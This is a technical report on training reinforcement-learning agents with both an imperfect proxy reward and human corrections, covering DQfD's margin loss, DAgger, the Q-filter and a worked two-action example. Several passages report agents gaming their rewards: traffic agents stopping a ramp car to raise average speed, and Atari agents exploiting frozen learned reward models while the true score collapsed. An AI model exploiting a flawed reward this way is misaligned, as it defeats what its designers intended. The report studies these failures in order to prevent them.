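# Learning from human corrections alongside an imperfect reward function

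## The two signals and how each can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a function returns after every action. Designers can rarely put everything they want into that function, so the agent usually trains on a proxy reward, which may omit or misweigh parts of the intended task. The agent never has access to the ground-truth reward, which would describe the task fully. A person watching the agent can supply a second signal by naming a better action, taking the controls or stopping the agent, but people make mistakes too. Several methods train an agent on both signals at once, and they differ mainly in how they handle conflicts between the two.

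A simulated car on a highway will do as a running example. In Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a documentation page for the open-source driving simulator highway-env, the default road has four lanes and fifty other vehicles, a drive lasts 40 seconds, and the agent makes one decision per second. The reward rises with speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and a collision costs one point. (The default also rewards keeping to the right, which the example ignores.)

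### Learning from reward

The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. On the highway, the state lists the vehicles the car observes, with the position and velocity of each, as in the setup of VIRAL, a software project that uses the same simulator. The actions are five, such as changing lane or speeding up. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

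$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives ten seconds from now counts as 0.90 of a point.

The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. An agent with an exact Q-function would only need to pick the action with the highest value in each state. It starts with a poor one and improves it from experience. After each step it knows the state, the action, the proxy reward $\tilde r$ and the next state $s'$, and from these it computes the one-step Bellman target $y$ and a squared loss:

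$$y = \tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the target network, an older copy of the Q-function that stays fixed for a while so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Suppose the car changes lane, receives 0.8 for its speed, and the target network gives the best action in the next state a value of 20. The target is then 0.8 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.6. If the current estimate is 19, the loss is 1.6² = 2.56, and training raises the estimate.

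A crash ends the drive, so the target for the last action is just the last reward. If no other action at that point would avoid the crash, this low value also lowers the target for the action before it, and so on back along the road. Information about anything else travels backwards through the states in the same way.

In actor-critic training, one network (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) learns the Q-function from a loss like the one above. Training then adjusts the actor's parameters to favor actions to which the critic gives higher Q-values. This is useful when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, and the agent cannot compare them all.

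### How a proxy reward fails

A proxy can be entirely correct and still make learning very slow. Suppose the car gets one point for reaching its exit, loses one for a crash, and gets nothing in between. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes, and this sparse reward may well preserve that order. But an untrained car rarely reaches the exit, and when it does, the learning algorithm has to assign credit back through a long chain of decisions.

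Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, argue that this delay tempts designers into reward shaping, adding rewards for behavior that usually leads to good results. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications they surveyed had done so, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalizing lane changes. Some shaping methods guarantee that the best policies stay the same. Without that guarantee, shaping may introduce a new error, such as discouraging a lane change the car should make to get away from an erratic driver. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an extreme case: a small decision process in which even a slight reward for an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there and never go on to the final one.

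A proxy can also leave something out. The speed-and-crash reward has no term for the distance to the vehicle ahead. According to Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, this is deliberate, and the car should learn to keep its distance because the vehicle in front could brake at any time. That is a reasonable expectation if sudden braking is common enough in training and a crash is penalized heavily enough. But the reward doesn't reflect passenger comfort even indirectly, so without a term for it, the car has no incentive to avoid jerky driving.

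Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a traffic simulation in which an omission does more damage. The true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their car merge from the ramp, but agents with larger networks stopped it there so that the many cars on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute because the car on the ramp was stuck. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error, in which the proxy uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept. Both this and what they call an error of scope, in which the proxy measures the right quantity in only some places, amount to omissions.

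They tested nine proxies in four environments, and in five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. According to their table, this happened with four of the five proxies that had ontological or scope errors, and with one of the four that only had wrong weights. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, but another finding is more useful to designers. In most of the cases where the true reward fell, it was positively correlated with the proxy, so checking that the two usually agree is not much of a safeguard.

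The weights in a reward function can be wrong by a surprising amount. Suppose the car on the highway earns one point for every second at 30 metres per second, nothing at 20, and minus one for a crash. Without discounting, a car that races for 20 seconds and then crashes scores 19, while a car that drives safely at 20 metres per second for the full 40 seconds scores 0. A crash penalty of 100 would rank the safe drive above the crash, but a fast car that crashed halfway through one drive in three would still average the same score as the slow one. For the two to average the same score when the fast car crashes in only one drive in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 400,000.

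Knox and colleagues ran this sort of check on published reward functions. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car left parked. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one of the nine was for a racing game. Raising the crash penalty may teach an agent that still drives badly not to move at all. And if most drives end with a negative total, the agent can lose less reward by crashing early, which is why the Farama Foundation keeps all rewards between 0 and 1.

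### What a correction contains

A person can spot tailgating even when no term in the reward function covers it. The form of the correction determines how much of that judgment reaches the agent.

Labeling afterwards puts the least time pressure on the labeler. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a labeler looks at a short recorded segment, picks a state in it and names a better action, called the corrective action. If nothing looks wrong, the labeler leaves the segment alone. Nobody is at risk while the labeler thinks. But the car never carries out the named action in that recording, so a labeler who names a lane change, for example, does not find out whether it would have worked.

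When a safety driver takes over a moving car, the agent receives a series of corrective actions that continues until the car is safe again. The takeover also marks the moment when the driver lost confidence in the agent. However, the driver has to pay constant attention, and the correction comes late, because the agent may have made the decision that led to the takeover several seconds before the first corrective action.

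An agent learns from an emergency stop only that something was wrong, not which of its last several decisions was at fault or what it should have done instead. Takeovers and stops both count as interventions, and official statistics combine them. California requires companies to report the miles their self-driving cars cover per "disengagement", meaning that the autonomous mode switched off, a safety driver took control, or both. Knox and colleagues criticize this figure, among other reasons, for ignoring how difficult the traffic was and how bad an outcome the driver averted. An agent that learns only from stops lacks the same context.

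### Imitation without a reward

Given enough corrective actions, one could drop the reward altogether. Behavior cloning does this: it treats the person's states and actions as examples and trains a policy to reproduce the action from the state, as one would train a classifier. The difficulty is that the policy's own mistakes change what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

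$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a drive (at most 1 per step), $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the cloned policy's error rate in states the person visits. For 40 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the extra cost can reach 16 out of a possible 40. The square comes from compounding. One slip takes the car to a part of the road for which it has no examples, and there it slips again.

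Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the states the agent actually reaches. The person drives first, and the agent learns to imitate those actions. Then the agent drives, alone or with the person's actions mixed in at random, while the person labels every state it reaches with the right action. The agent trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost now grows as $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any available policy achieves over the collected states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the person takes over right after it. Where people can recover quickly from a mistake, $u$ is small and the growth is linear in the length of the drive.

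In DAgger, a person must keep naming actions while the car does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that people doing this experience something like a lag in the controls and tend to overcorrect, as pilots do when they fight an aircraft's oscillations. In their human-gated version, the person takes over when the car enters an unsafe situation, drives without interruption until it is safe, and hands back control. Only the actions from these stretches become labels. On a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles, their policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavior cloning had one collision and six road departures. The test was short, and Kelly and colleagues warn against drawing strong statistical conclusions from it.

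The experiment does show that imitation needs many labels. Each method started with 10,000 and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds, for the narrow task of driving on a two-lane road. In a state no one has labeled, an imitator can rely only on how closely that state resembles labeled ones, whereas a reward function can score every state the car visits with almost no effort.

The other limitation is that the person can be wrong, and more labels would not fix this. Both bounds above start from $J(\pi^*)$, the person's own cost. For example, a driver who habitually brakes too late will train a car that brakes too late.

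### Noise, bias and the case for combining the signals

That habit is an example of bias, which is error in the same direction each time. Noise is error that averages out over many labels or rewards. Human labels are often noisy. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) observes that a demonstrator acts on memory as well as the current state, and so may act differently in the same state at different times. If a driver names the correct lane seven times out of ten and errs in no particular direction, enough labels will reveal the correct lane. A steady reaction delay is closer to bias, because every label then belongs to a slightly earlier state. In Atari games, Jiang and colleagues found that more labels from systematically weaker labelers tended to make the agent worse, while more labels with random errors mixed in did not necessarily do so.

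The same distinction holds for rewards. A speedometer that reads a little high or low at random adds noise, and the squared loss pulls the Q-function towards the average of its targets, where much of that noise cancels. Omitted terms and wrong weights are bias. Longer training does not help against them and can hurt. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, true and proxy reward at first rose together, and then further training drove the true reward down. (Sparsity is neither noise nor bias, only a shortage of information.)

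When the reward and the person conflict, the agent's best response depends on which of them is biased. If only the reward is biased, the agent should always side with the person, and if only the person is biased, it should always side with the reward. If both are biased, either policy will sometimes be wrong, so the agent needs a way to tell when to follow each.

The hope in that last case depends on a hypothesis from Jiang and colleagues that the two signals are probably wrong in different states and can therefore correct each other. On the highway, for example, the reward doesn't account for tailgating, but any passenger would notice it. The passenger may label carelessly on an empty road, but rewarding speed works well there. Jiang and colleagues present this as an intuition with experimental support, and leave to future work what assumptions would guarantee it.

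Errors spread to earlier decisions because Bellman targets carry values backwards. For example, a reward that overrates a narrow gap also inflates the value of the lane change leading into it. If a person corrects only the last second before danger, the earlier decisions still have high estimated values.

The hypothesis fails outright when both errors have a common cause. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches may write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. The paper's argument covers only rewards, but the same supervisor would presumably also name the wrong switch when asked for a corrective action. Likewise, an engineer who overestimates the car's brakes may see no need for a distance term, and then not intervene as a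 passenger when the car tailgates. Researchers can also introduce a common cause into an experiment by accident. If they train a simulated labeler on the proxy reward, the labeler cannot learn what that reward omits.

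## Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations: the margin loss and the mixed objective

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017) trained agents on rewards and recorded human play at the same time. Its method, DQfD, adds an imitation term, the margin loss, to the ordinary Q-learning loss. This term can be computed from just a state and the action a person considers right in that state, so it applies to corrective actions as well as full demonstrations.

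### The margin loss

Suppose a labeler names the action $a^L$ in state $s$. The margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a^L,a)\big] - Q(s,a^L)$$

where $l(a^L,a)$ is 0 if $a$ is the labeled action and a fixed positive number $C$ otherwise. Every unlabeled action thus gets a bonus of $C$ before the comparison. If the labeled action still has the highest total, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero.

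Suppose $C = 0.8$, as in DQfD, and a car is catching up with a slow truck. The labeler says the car should brake.

| | Brake (labeled) | Keep speed | Change lane | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied: Q-values | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | |
| Satisfied: with bonus | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 12.0 − 12.0 = 0 |
| Violated: Q-values | 11.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | |
| Violated: with bonus | 11.0 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 − 11.0 = 1.3 |

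In the violated case the loss equals Q(keep speed) + 0.8 − Q(brake). Its derivative with respect to each action's value is +1 for keeping speed, −1 for braking and 0 for changing lane. Gradient descent therefore lowers Q(keep speed) and raises Q(brake) at the same rate, until they reach 10.85 and 11.65 and the gap is 0.8. The loss has no direct effect on the value of changing lane, but the three actions share a network, so an update to one usually shifts the others a little.

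The loss is also positive when the labeled action already has the highest Q-value but leads by less than $C$. It depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding 100 to all three would not change it. The margin loss can therefore rank the actions in a state, but it carries no information about how good the state is.

### Why value learning needs it

Recordings of a competent driver contain only some of the possible actions. If the driver always braked behind trucks, the data don't show what happens when the car keeps its speed there. The network still outputs a Q-value for keeping speed, but the data don't constrain that value.

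The Bellman target uses the maximum value over next actions, so an overestimate for one action can spread to the actions before it. Suppose braking has an accurate value of 20 and keeping speed has, by accident, a value of 30. The preceding action, with a reward of 0.8, then gets a target of 0.8 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.5, when it should be 20.6. The action before that gets about 31.0. If keeping speed had accidentally been valued at 10 instead, the targets would have been correct, because the maximum would have been the 20 for braking.

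An agent that trains only on recordings cannot try keeping its speed, see the result and correct the estimate, as an agent that was driving eventually would. The margin loss solves this by pushing the value of keeping speed at least 0.8 below that of braking. The maximum over actions is then the value of braking, for which the recordings contain real rewards.

The margin loss also depends on the temporal-difference loss. Hester and colleagues point out that with the margin loss alone, nothing would tie the values of consecutive states together. The agent could imitate the demonstrator, but its Q-function would be a poor starting point for learning from reward.

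### From policy iteration to deep networks

The idea is older than DQfD. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, built it into policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the Q-function of the current policy and switching to a policy that picks the highest-valued actions. In the estimation step they solved

$$\min_{Q,\,\xi}\; \|Q - T^{\pi}Q\|^2 + \lambda J^2(Q) + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i \quad \text{with} \quad Q(s_i,a_i^L) - \max_{a \neq a_i^L} Q(s_i,a) \ge 1 - \xi_i$$

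The first term measures how far $Q$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for the current policy $\pi$, and the second penalizes complicated functions. The constraint requires the $Q$-value of each of the $m$ expert actions to exceed that of every other action by at least 1, but the slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$ allows violations, which the third term penalizes. When each $\xi_i$ is as small as the constraint allows, the third term equals $\alpha$ times the average margin loss with $C = 1$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves learning from reward, while a very large $\alpha$ gives pure imitation.

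Kim and colleagues wanted a method that would work with few or flawed examples. In one test, a simulated car had to accelerate from 2 to 7 metres per second, and the expert picked a random action half the time. Imitation alone performed worse as a result, but the method that combined imitation with reward still did well. In another test, a small robot had to navigate around furniture after a single demonstration. After about 18 minutes of training with the combined method, it reached the goal in 36.1 seconds, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. It did not reach the goal using imitation or reward alone.

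However, in the car simulation the researchers knew how good the expert was and chose the weight accordingly, setting $\alpha/m$ to 1 when the expert was optimal and to 0.01 when it was not. Random actions also introduce only noise, not bias.

Chemali and Lazaric (2015), in *Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations*, object that the two parts of this problem can conflict even if the expert is perfect. The Bellman term estimates the value of the agent's current policy, and under a bad policy the expert's action may not have the highest value. Overtaking, for example, is a good idea only if the car can drive competently in the other lane.

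Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, avoided this conflict by using the Bellman equation for the best policy, with a maximum over next actions. If the expert is near-optimal, its actions should have the highest values under that equation too. They also wrote the imitation term in the form shown at the start of this section and added it to the Bellman term with a weight $\lambda$. This made the optimization problem non-convex and harder to solve, which they handled by building the Q-function out of 30 small decision trees. On a simulated three-lane highway, their method did clearly better than that of Kim and colleagues. But they computed their expert from the same reward that the learner received, so only sampling error could make the demonstrations conflict with the reward.

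Chemali and Lazaric tested the effect of a worse expert on small, randomly generated decision problems. When the expert chose wrongly a quarter of the time, putting a light weight on its actions beat learning from reward alone, while a heavy weight did worse than reward alone. When the expert was wrong half the time, the light weight made little difference and the heavy weight still hurt performance. The right weight therefore depends on the expert's quality, which the designer may not know.

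### DQfD's objective and training

DQfD brings the same combination to deep Q-networks, in which a neural network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. Its mixed objective has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQfD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{1-step}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{n-step}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{decay}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{1-step}}$ is the one-step Bellman loss. DQfD uses a variant called double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value. This reduces overestimation, though it provides no data on actions nobody tried.
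- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{n-step}}$ is the n-step loss, with $n = 10$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$. Its target adds up ten actual rewards before it relies on an estimate: $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10}\max_a \bar Q(s_{t+10},a)$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}$ is the margin loss, with $C = 0.8$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{decay}}$ is weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters of the network, with $\lambda_3 = 10^{-5}$. It is there to keep the network from memorizing a small set of demonstrations.

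The n-step loss passes information about rewards back to earlier moves faster. If a player collects a key and opens a door five moves later, the ten-step target for the first move immediately includes the points for the door, whereas one-step targets would need several rounds of updates to carry them back. However, those ten rewards depend on what the player did, so a blunder on the fourth move lowers the target for the first, even if the first move was excellent. Jiang and colleagues, who also use this loss, acknowledge that it lacks a theoretical foundation when the aim is to learn the best policy, but keep it because it spreads the values learned from corrections faster.

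Training has two phases. For the first 750,000 updates, the network trains only on demonstrations, with all four losses. Then the agent starts to play, choosing a random action 1 percent of the time, and stores its experience in a replay buffer, a memory from which it draws training examples. New experience eventually replaces old experience, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations, because the agent's own actions aren't evidence of what a person would do.

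A priority rule samples examples more often when their recent Bellman error is large. It also adds a constant to each priority, 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own experience. The mix of the two therefore changes during training. In the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the agent used the demonstrations more and more as it reached new screens. But the weight of the margin loss stays fixed, and the method has no way to identify a mistaken demonstration.

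### What the Atari experiments found

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. One person played each game three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with pure imitation and with a reward-only agent that had the same network and most of the same refinements. They averaged each method's results over four runs.

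DQfD's clearest benefit came early in training. Over the first million steps it outscored the reward-only agent in 41 of the 42 games, and the reward-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD had a higher mean score than the imitation agent in 39 games and beat the demonstrator's best score in 14. In 11 games it scored higher than any of the deep reinforcement learning results it was compared with, though that comparison is now only of historical interest.

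The final scores are less one-sided. Hester and colleagues compared each agent's best three million steps, and the reward-only agent had the higher mean score in 22 of the 42 games, often by a small amount. The demonstrations made the biggest lasting difference in games where random exploration rarely finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD averaged 4,638 points and the reward-only agent 0.1, though DQfD was still far below the human demonstrator, who never scored below 32,300. In Video Pinball, DQfD averaged about 19,000 and the reward-only agent about 101,000. The demonstrator's best score was 32,420, so the demonstrations may have held DQfD back, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

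Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations tests the margin loss and the n-step loss by removing each in turn. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as one would expect if the untried actions kept their arbitrary values. Removing the n-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much. Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer without any imitation loss also worked much worse than DQfD. All these comparisons cover only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and DQfD had set a record in both.

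One of the comparisons replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. It converts the Q-values into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the labeled action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a^L)$$

For the satisfied example above, with values of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.5, the probability of braking is 0.63 and the loss is 0.46. Gradient descent would raise the value of braking and lower the other two, even though braking already leads by 1.0. This push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The margin loss is already zero, so it doesn't interfere with the Bellman losses as they set the values.

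This may be why the margin loss did better in both games, though Hester and colleagues don't test the explanation. The margin loss also distorts values, because it pushes two actions 0.8 apart even when they are almost equally good, and a gap of 0.8 matters much more in a game that awards one point at a time than in one that awards thousands.

### What DQfD assumes

DQfD relies on the reward being correct and the demonstrations being good. Its rewards come from the same game the person was playing, and its only imitation target is the action that person took. If the two loss terms disagree in a demonstrated state, the result depends on their fixed weights and the size of the disagreement, not on which signal is right (the next section gives a two-action example). Jiang and colleagues observe that most work combining rewards and demonstrations assumes the reward is correct, and usually that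 the demonstrations are good as well.

Neither assumption held perfectly even on Atari. Earlier deep Q-networks had trained with every reward capped at 1, which in the game Private Eye gave the agent no reason to prefer a reward of 25,000 to one of 10. Hester and colleagues blamed this cap for many of the games where people outscored such agents. They replaced each reward $r$ with $\text{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4. This puts single rewards in the right order, but five rewards of 10 still add up to more than one of 25,000. So DQfD still trained on a proxy with distorted weights, though a much better one than the capped reward.

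The demonstrator was often mediocre too. In Pong the person never won a game, but DQfD won comfortably. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, argue that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. DQfD still did so in 14 games, probably because the loss acts directly only in recorded states, and a better player soon reaches states outside the recordings.

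A demonstration records the reward and next state that followed the demonstrated action, so DQfD can apply its Bellman losses to that action. When a labeler only names a corrective action afterwards, the margin loss can still raise that action's value, but there is no observed outcome to check the value against.

### Replacing the game's reward with a learned one

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption of a correct reward in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents never saw the game's score. Instead, an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give higher total reward to the preferred clips. DQfD then trained the agent on the reward model's output and on demonstrations, with a margin of 1. In most runs the annotator was a program that knew the true score,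 so the researchers could separate errors in the reward model from errors in the labels.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, agents trained with this combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. But Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any of the games, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. They found behavior for which the reward model predicted too much reward, and the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed. These agents used DQfD's training objective, so the margin loss was presumably active and failed to prevent this.

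Continued labeling prevented the exploitation. When the annotator compared new clips throughout training, the exploit appeared in those clips, the annotator marked it as worse, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. This supports collecting human feedback throughout training, since a demonstration recorded at the beginning cannot address an exploit the agent finds later.

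Seaquest shows that good demonstrations may not compensate for a wrong weight in the reward. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, which an agent could more than offset by staying underwater and shooting. Their agents never learned to surface and scored around 500, although the demonstrations averaged more than 74,000 points and must have included surfacing. DQfD trained on the game's own reward reached about 12,400.

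When people replaced the program as annotators, their labels were both noisy and biased. They mislabeled 5 to 10 percent of pairs, and simulated errors at that rate did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their systematic biases did more harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator gave lower ratings to clips in which the character died, which the true score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

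Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the margin loss during training. This raised the score in Enduro, a racing game in which the demonstrator was weak. But the score fell as the loss faded in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations. A schedule that reduces imitation everywhere at the same rate cannot suit both cases.

### Continuous actions and the Q-filter

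The margin loss compares the labeled action with every other one, which is easy with 18 joystick positions but not with a steering angle. In actor-critic training the usual replacement is a behavior-cloning term in the actor's loss. If the actor's action in state $s_i$ is $\pi(s_i)$ and the demonstrated one is $a_i^L$, the term is

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i^L\|^2$$

When the driver steers by 5 degrees and the actor by 2, the term contributes 9, and its gradient moves the actor towards 5. Nair and colleagues add this gradient to the actor's usual one, which moves the actor towards actions with higher Q-values. The critic also trains on the demonstrated transitions, but only through the Bellman loss, whereas DQfD also applies an imitation loss to the Q-function.

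They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. It succeeded 99 percent of the time at stacking three blocks, with a reward only when all three were in place. Behavior cloning alone succeeded 1 percent of the time, and learning from reward alone never did. Starting with behavior cloning and then switching to reward did no better than cloning. Cloning had trained the actor but not the critic, so the critic's gradients wiped out the actor's skills almost immediately after the switch. DQfD avoids this failure by training its Q-function on both demonstrations and reward from the start.

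A permanent cloning term ties the actor to the demonstrator's mistakes. To loosen it, Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter, which keeps a demonstrated action in the loss only if the critic gives it a higher value than the actor's own:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i^L\|^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i^L) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic values the driver's 5 degrees at 20.0 and the actor's 2 degrees at 19.5, imitation continues. Once the actor outputs an angle that the critic values at 20.3, the driver's example stops contributing to the imitation loss in that state. The filter therefore removes imitation state by state, while the schedule of Ibarz and colleagues faded it in all states together. When stacking three blocks, the agent learned faster with the filter than without it. Results on taller stacks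 were mixed and come from only one or two runs per method.

The Q-filter is designed to resolve conflicts between labels and the reward in the reward's favor, because the critic learns only from reward. The filter can discard a label that is worse according to the reward, but it cannot use a label to detect that the reward is wrong. The speed-and-crash reward, for example, has no term for distance. If the driver eases off to leave a gap and the actor closes in, a critic that has learned this reward accurately might value closing in at 20.0 and easing off at 19.0. The filter then discards the driver's action, which contains the information that the reward lacks. More training would reinforce this ranking.

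The human signal then helps only with exploration. The cloning term can point the actor to a distant action that the critic already values more highly but that small adjustments would not reach. The block-stacking robot needed this help because its reward correctly described the finished stack, but the robot still had to find one. The filter therefore suits a task where the reward is correct and the person is biased, but not the reverse. If both are biased, it corrects only the person's errors. Even with a correct reward, it needs a reasonably accurate critic, which an agent doesn't have early in training.

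*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) softens the rule with a tolerance $\epsilon$, so that a label stays if

$$Q(s_i,a_i^L) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - \epsilon\,|Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))|$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a value of 20.0 for the actor's action, the threshold drops to 19.6. The driver's decision to ease off, valued at 19.0, would still fall below it. An $\epsilon$ of 0.06 would let that decision pass, but it would also pass any real driving mistake that reduces the proxy reward by the same amount.

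## A two-action example: which signal wins when they disagree

Hester and colleagues call rewards and demonstrations mathematically dissimilar training signals, and warn that naive ways of combining them can have disastrous results. The example below, which is original to this report, uses a single state with two actions to show how the signals interact. It is idealized in that the Q-values are stored in a table rather than computed by a neural network, so changing one does not affect the others.

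A car is close behind a truck at the last decision of a drive. It can close in (action $a$) or ease off (action $b$). Because the drive ends there, the Bellman target for each action is just its proxy reward: $y_a = 1.0$ for closing in and $y_b = 0.6$ for easing off. A person looks at the recording and labels the state with $b$. The training data contain each action half the time, and the margin is $C = 0.05$, as in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. With only two actions, the margin loss is $\max(0,\, Q_a + C - Q_b)$, so the mixed objective in this state is

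$$\tfrac12 (Q_a - y_a)^2 + \tfrac12 (Q_b - y_b)^2 + w\,\max(0,\; Q_a + C - Q_b)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the imitation term.

### The threshold

As long as $b$ leads by less than the margin, the last term has a slope of $+w$ in $Q_a$ and $-w$ in $Q_b$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$Q_a = y_a - w, \qquad Q_b = y_b + w$$

The correction moves each value by $w$, one down and one up. The car eases off if $Q_b > Q_a$, which means

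$$w > \frac{y_a - y_b}{2} = 0.2$$

To gain the full margin as well, $b$ needs a weight of $(y_a - y_b + C)/2 = 0.225$. Above that value, the margin loss is zero and increasing the weight has no further effect.

| Weight $w$ | $Q_a$ (close in) | $Q_b$ (ease off) | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | closes in |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | closes in |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | tie |
| 0.225 or more | 0.775 | 0.825 | eases off |

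At $w = 0.1$ the person has named the better action, training has taken the label into account, and the car still closes in.

This is a small case of a general result. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (Zhou and Lange, 2011) describes exact penalty methods, which replace a constraint $h \le 0$ with a penalty $\rho \max(0, h)$. For convex problems like this one, the penalty enforces the constraint exactly once $\rho$ exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the rest of the loss rises as the constraint tightens. Here the multiplier is 0.225. The paper also shows that, for quadratic objectives with linear constraints, the solution moves in straight segments as $\rho$ grows, as in the table. So when Kim and colleagues treat expert actions as constraints that the learner may violate for a penalty, the penalty's weight determines whether the constraints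 hold.

The slope of the imitation term is $w$ whether $b$ trails by 0.01 or by 100, while the gradient of a squared Bellman loss grows with the distance from its target. A large enough proxy error will therefore override any fixed weight. If the proxy overrated closing in so much that the gap between the targets was 4 instead of 0.4, the threshold would be 2. Multiplying every reward by ten would also raise the threshold to 2, even though it doesn't change which behavior the reward favors.

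Other imitation losses have thresholds too. With the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, the weight has to exceed 0.4 in this example. Squaring the margin loss makes its gradient grow with the violation, but at the same margin the threshold is 2 and still rises in proportion to the gap between the targets.

The inequality does not include how good the two actions actually are. The person gives the same label whether closing in is slightly uncomfortable for the passengers or often ends in a collision, and the label has an equally strong effect in both cases.

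### One weight for two kinds of error

Now suppose the person is wrong. The truck is about to leave the road, so closing in is fine, but the person has asked for more distance out of habit. The numbers in the example stay the same, so the car ignores the bad advice if $w$ is below 0.2 and follows it if $w$ is above. A designer who knows that only one of the signals is biased can set the weight accordingly. If both are biased, some states may need a low weight and others a high one, which a single weight can't provide.

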